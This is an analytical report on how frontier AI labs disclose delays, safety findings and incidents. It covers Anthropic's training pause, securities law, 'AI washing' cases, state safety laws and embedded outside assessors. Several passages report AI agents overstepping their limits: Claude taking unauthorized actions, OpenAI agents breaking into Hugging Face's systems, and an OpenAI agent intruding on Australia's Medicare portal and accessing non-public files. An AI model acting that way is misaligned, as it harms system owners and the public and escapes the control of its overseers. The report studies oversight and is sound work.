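- **Waiting period.** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.
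- **Staff.** It had moved dozens of technical people from model-building teams to safety and security work for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Anthropic had slowed down before, although this looks like a reversal of what it told investors in October. On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing new product features. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) described the pause as lasting several weeks. In its post about these changes, Anthropic also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism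 for coordinated pacing" across the industry. It was already taking small steps alone while arguing that large ones required the whole industry.

Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed pretraining a new base model to strengthen protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned that such measures could slow it relative to competitors and affect revenue. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported the passage on October 26, so it was in the original filing. The stage of training and the security reason match Amodei's essay, and the length of the delay roughly matches, but neither Anthropic nor Amodei has said whether this was the same delay. If it was, investors could have read about most of it five weeks before his announcement.

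Amodei also had to reconcile the business plan with his warnings. He described AI-assisted research as a spectrum, from routine coding help to models that build their successors with no human involvement, and thought it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to reach the far end. Anthropic can consistently pursue routine coding help and reject full automation, but it profits from moving towards full automation, and a voluntary 14-day wait does little to help it decide where it should stop.

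### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half its lead if its next model came out six weeks late.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported the estimates, which are medians of very wide ranges.

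| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's rapid improvement | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

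On this estimate, each day of delay to pretraining postpones the danger by one to two hours. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep testing new methods during the six weeks and use the best of them in January, so the later run may produce a better model than the earlier one would have. The waiting period postpones the danger for longer because it applies again with every new model and slows the research itself.

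Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Lifland would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments negotiate. But he praised the waiting period, so he wasn't dismissing everything Anthropic offered. His result is compatible with Amodei's "very substantial", since a company can lose a good part of its lead to a delay that doesn't change much for the world.

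### How investors responded

Anthropic completed its offering even though investors had worried about growth and politics. Radar Digital reported resistance to a $1.5 trillion valuation. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported doubts about a November listing, citing four people familiar with investor discussions. *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, November 17, 2026) added fears of an AI bubble, rising financing costs and Democrats' promises to crack down on the industry.

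On November 30, after Amodei's essay appeared, the shares opened about 7% higher. They closed at $106.45, up $14.57 and 28% above the offering price. The shares sold in the offering gained about $16 billion that day.

An event study isn't much use here because Anthropic's shares were in only their seventh day of trading, so there was no past year from which to estimate how they usually move with the market. Even with a beta of 2, the market would have had to rise about 8% to explain the gain, which almost never happens in a day. The rise was therefore almost certainly specific to Anthropic, but the essay wasn't the only news about the company. Nolan reports rumours from that weekend that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed them as overblown, but on December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the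 cryptography that protects the internet. Investors who believed the rumours may have bought shares on November 30 because they thought Anthropic had an unusually powerful model.

Investors may also have liked the essay. If they were worried about a political backlash, a lab that looked responsible might have seemed less likely to face harsh regulation. Or they may have concluded that a six-week slowdown would cost very little. We can't tell from the price which explanation is right, but it weakens any claim that Anthropic's caution hurt it in the stock market.

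### Why Anthropic slowed down

There are reasons to believe Amodei's explanation. Moving more than 100 people, several of them senior, off model-building is expensive for a company whose business depends on having the best model, and the release pause may lose it sales. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October Amodei had also listed earlier choices he said Anthropic had made for safety, including turning away firms controlled from China and holding back Mythos for four months, nine weeks of them publicly. Mowshowitz was less impressed with this record, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see.

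How much the slowdown costs Anthropic depends on what the chips were used for. Much of its spending is on contracts it has to pay either way, but it can use the computing capacity they cover to serve customers or run experiments. A lab whose training run wasn't ready in November would lose nothing by announcing a delay until January. By Spence's test, the announcement alone is therefore a weak signal of commitment.

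Amodei was open about wanting to influence others. He called the measures a "demonstration of our belief in these principles" and placed them after a proposal for legislation. According to his "Race to the Top" theory, responsible practices spread when they help a company compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect on customers and the press. Anthropic can therefore be both sincere and signalling, although signalling gives it a reason to overstate its sacrifices. Mowshowitz objects that the company has to stay near the front to have this influence, so its rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

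Pressure from inside Anthropic had also been growing. Coxon had joined earlier in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety, and in the following months several prominent safety researchers broke with the company, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI. Shortly before the shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI, and Coxon spoke to them.

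The protest came too late to have caused a training delay that began in November, and certainly too late if the S-1 described the same delay, but Coxon's resignation came early enough to have done so. Of the measures, the 14-day wait best matches the critics' complaints because it deals directly with AI improving AI. No published document shows that staff demanded the wait or that management adopted it to keep them. Fear of losing researchers would be a reasonable motive for a company that competes so hard for them, but so far the only evidence for it is that the complaints came before the wait.

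Anthropic had slowed training two or three times since July and disclosed at least one delay to investors without much publicity, so it probably delayed the run for the security reasons it gave. Amodei then probably used the delay to support his case for regulation. The staff moves are the strongest evidence that Anthropic made a real sacrifice, provided those people stay where they are.

Several kinds of evidence could overturn this. Internal schedules would show whether the model was ready to train in November and how much of the reserved computing capacity stood idle. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check both. Board minutes or messages from October would show whether managers discussed theft, new laws or resignations when they decided. The delay involved hardly any sacrifice if they had already planned to restart in January because new chips would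 arrive then, but a real one if they chose it against the advice of the sales and research teams.

The decision in January will also be informative. Anthropic's original responsible scaling policy was stricter about such moments. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described it as a pledge to stop building if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the latest version contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". Amodei has likewise left the decision to restart to the company's own judgement. If Anthropic publishes the security and alignment standards it was waiting for, along with test results showing that the model's protections meet them, outsiders can judge whether the six weeks achieved anything. A longer delay while a rival released a stronger model would be even better evidence, because an unprepared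 lab could easily fake the first six weeks, while falling behind would be much harder for Anthropic to accept.

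## Who decides what a lab may and must disclose

In nearly every case so far, a lab's managers chose what to announce and when. US law doesn't require AI labs to publish their research, but managers must avoid misleading investors. Since 2025, a few governments have also required labs to publish safety documents and report certain accidents. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who get working access inside a lab and some right to publish what they find.

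### Internal review

A researcher at a large lab usually needs approval from managers, and often from lawyers and security staff, before publishing a paper or blog post. The lab can enforce this through employment contracts, and a researcher who publishes without permission risks losing their job.

Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in the years after ChatGPT's release. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report on the change, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considers "strategic" have to wait six months, and researchers often have to persuade several members of staff before publishing, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher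 couldn't imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI later built its GPT models on it.

Such an embargo is an ordinary business precaution. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also cites the Financial Times for a more troubling claim, that DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If that is right, readers should discount the papers that do appear, because unfavorable results have been left out. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it gave the affected company time to fix them before publication. The complaints came from people who may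 have had papers rejected, and outsiders can't check their claims because DeepMind doesn't publish a list of the papers it turns down.

Strict publication review may lead some staff to leave a lab. Fortune (2026) reported data from the research firm Zeki on people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, of whom 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The departures coincided with the new rules, but also with Meta's very large pay offers and Anthropic's rapid growth, so the rules may have contributed little.

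OpenAI's dispute was over economic research. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left as a result. One was Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who moved to METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Wired wrote that Cunningham had told colleagues the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that companies releasing AI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. His argument doesn't justify publishing less, since a company can do both.

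### What labs may tell investors

US securities law bans false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of any security. It also bans half-truths, which mislead by leaving out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The ban on defrauding investors covers private fundraising as well as stock market offerings. Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, never listed its shares, but it raised more than $700 million from private investors, partly through misleading demonstrations of its machine. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding them. An AI lab that rigged a demonstration for one wealthy backer could face the same charges.

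If a company misleads investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and the investors can sue for their losses. Investors who sue under the main antifraud rule have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. Silence is usually legal, and in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court decided that investors can't sue under that rule over a pure omission. A lab may therefore say nothing about a failed training run, but it may not tell investors that training is going well after the run has failed.

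Stricter rules apply when a company prepares to sell shares to the public. Before it publicly files a registration statement, it generally may not offer the shares, and the SEC can treat publicity that raises investors' interest as an offer. After it files, most written offers must take the form of a prospectus. If the company breaks these rules, buyers can demand their money back for up to a year, and the SEC can delay the offering. In 2004 Google had to add a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine published it just before the share sale.

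A company can still announce results during this period. One exemption protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, provided they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to keep them from being recirculated later. It would cover OpenAI's September 2026 press call about the Navier-Stokes proof if the company filed publicly more than 30 days afterwards. Another exemption lets a company that isn't yet public keep releasing factual business information of a kind it has regularly released. The information must be meant for people such as customers and suppliers rather than investors, and its timing and form must match earlier releases. A lab that posts benchmark scores with every new model can probably keep doing so, but this exemption doesn't cover forecasts about what the next model will do.

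Companies usually stay cautious about what they say for 25 days after their shares begin trading, when dealers may have to give buyers the prospectus. Amodei published his essay on slowing down 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the rules don't stop a lab's chief executive from discussing important plans.

A 1995 law gives listed companies some protection for their forecasts. Investors who sue over a forecast lose if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour. That exclusion makes sense because buyers in an initial offering have little public history against which to judge a company's predictions. Congress also excluded companies that don't yet file regular public reports, so a private lab's projections to its backers aren't protected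 either.

The company's liability is also stricter for the registration statement. Investors only have to prove that the document contained a material falsehood or left out something it needed to include, not that the company meant to mislead them. Courts may still dismiss a claim about a forecast if the document warned specifically of what went wrong. This helps explain why Anthropic's S-1 has 94 pages of risks.

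### The "AI washing" cases

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. The SEC brought most of the cases below. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought the DoNotPay and Workado cases.

| Company | False or unsupported claim | Penalty or charge |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | It fed clients' spending and social media data into AI that picked investments | $225,000 |
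| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| Rimar Capital (2024) | It had an AI system that traded automatically for clients | $310,000 in fines for two executives, one of whom also repaid about $214,000 |
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one, though it had never tested this | $193,000 |
| Presto Automation (2025) | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, though people helped with most of them | An order to stop, but no fine |
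| Nate (2025) | Its shopping app completed most purchases automatically, though contractors did the work by hand | Criminal and civil fraud charges against its founder |
| Workado (2025) | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, though a test on general text found 53% | An order to stop, but no fine |

All seven companies were small, and most of the false claims concerned facts an investigator could check. For example, payroll records can show whether contractors in the Philippines were making Nate's purchases. The charges against Nate's founder are the most serious because investors had put more than $40 million into the company.

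These laws are harder to apply to the disputes over frontier models. OpenAI's December 2024 scores for o3 came from a real test, and Meta labelled its Llama 4 entry on LMArena as experimental. A lab that reports only the best of a thousand results may be telling a half-truth, but investors would have to prove that the omitted results mattered to them. Vague boasts about transforming science carry even less legal risk, since courts usually hold that no reasonable investor relies on them. The FTC's Workado case is the closest precedent because the agency compared an advertised score with an independent one, but it acted to protect the product's customers and imposed no fine.

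### Safety reports required by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several kinds of incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

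New York's RAISE Act follows the same general approach as California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's. In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which they must obey whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

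| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **False statements** | Bans materially misleading ones about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Also bans materially misleading ones | Fines for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information |
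| **Whistleblowers** | Protects staff who work on safety risks and report serious dangers | No protection in the act itself | Protected by EU whistleblower law; the code also rules out retaliation |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws replace promises that were difficult to enforce. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google had made the model available in March and published the first version of the report in April. It said that the March release was experimental and that it had kept its commitments. The lawmakers could do little except complain. Under SB 53, California's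 attorney general could ask a court to fine Google for a similar delay, though they might still argue about whether an experimental release counts.

Labs write their own frameworks under SB 53, and the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. It prohibits labs from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, such as by stating intentions instead of fixed limits. Labs may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to describe each kind of redaction and keep the full text for five years.

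Both state laws also face political opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the labs have to keep complying with both laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

An assessor inside a lab can examine evidence that the lab would never publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. On October 15 Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said evaluators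 shouldn't own shares in the company they assess (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

Anthropic can still redact evidence. Under these terms, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster.

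METR's right to publish let readers see that Anthropic's public report was vaguer than its private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was accurate and probably wouldn't count as misleading under SB 53, but it made the result sound more reassuring than the company's own analysis did. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's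 early warning threshold.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. Anthropic refused to hand over the full report or the missing information, so legislators can see no more of METR's evidence than the public can. Its regional head, White (2026), replied that the material was commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

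Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had warned in September about relying on assessors' private judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control, so an assessor can't simply check a lab against a standard, and experts can't develop one without seeing the evidence. METR's experience supports her, since its team found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is also reasonable, particularly when the evidence concerns how to build better models faster. Giving a regulator or a parliamentary committee a confidential copy would partly address both concerns, but Anthropic has already refused one such request.

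### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI used to have much more control over what its testers published. According to contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms vary by assessor.

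- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publicly explain the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
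- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it said it would take no payment and would report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

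The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because a lab's strongest models are often unreleased. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some directors will see them. That is an improvement on 2022, when directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, but the public would have to trust the committee to act.

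Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its own access wasn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

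Limits on conversations matter more because OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team a few weeks earlier, around the beginning of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR's audit of the Hugging Face incident. He said a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Another, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email, which the company had given her access to for recruiting. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify limiting outside auditors.

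*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on information, and it didn't link the firings to METR. Without the details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. The case shows a limit of SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside assessors such as METR, so an employee who tells them something without permission may not be protected by it.

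### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach that month and told OpenAI's Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may have been affected. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that nobody was believed to have lost personal information.

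For about three months, the Australian government didn't know that someone else's AI had been inside its system. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts to trace who knew what and when, and also describes delays and worries in Canberra. The government may therefore have caused some of the delay before the public found out.

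California's 15-day reporting deadline probably didn't apply. SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents", which are mostly events that cause death or injury, or in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. An agent copying files from a statistics website doesn't obviously qualify. Even if it did, the law would have required OpenAI to tell California's emergency office, but not Australia. The 15 days also start only when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that monitors its agents poorly has more time to report.

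New York's law wasn't yet in force. The European code covers serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and security breaches of the model itself. A brief intrusion into an Australian website probably falls outside all of these, and reports under the code go to European regulators. Australia's own privacy law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal information they hold, so the duty fell on the agency running the portal, which didn't know about the intrusion. Officials also didn't believe the agent had taken any personal information.

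Securities law wouldn't have required prompt disclosure either. OpenAI had no listed shares in June, so it could stay silent as long as it told investors nothing that the breach made misleading. It would have to consider the breach when drafting a prospectus, but that could be months later, and the prospectus would be written for investors.

OpenAI's embedded assessors hadn't started work in June. If they had, Apollo might have found the breach while checking how models behave in internal use. Apollo could have raised this with OpenAI and perhaps published it later, subject to redactions. Under its published terms, Transluce can take concerns to the board's safety committee, but the terms don't mention a right to warn an outside victim directly. OpenAI's managers would still have decided whether to tell Australia, and they had the most to lose from the publicity.
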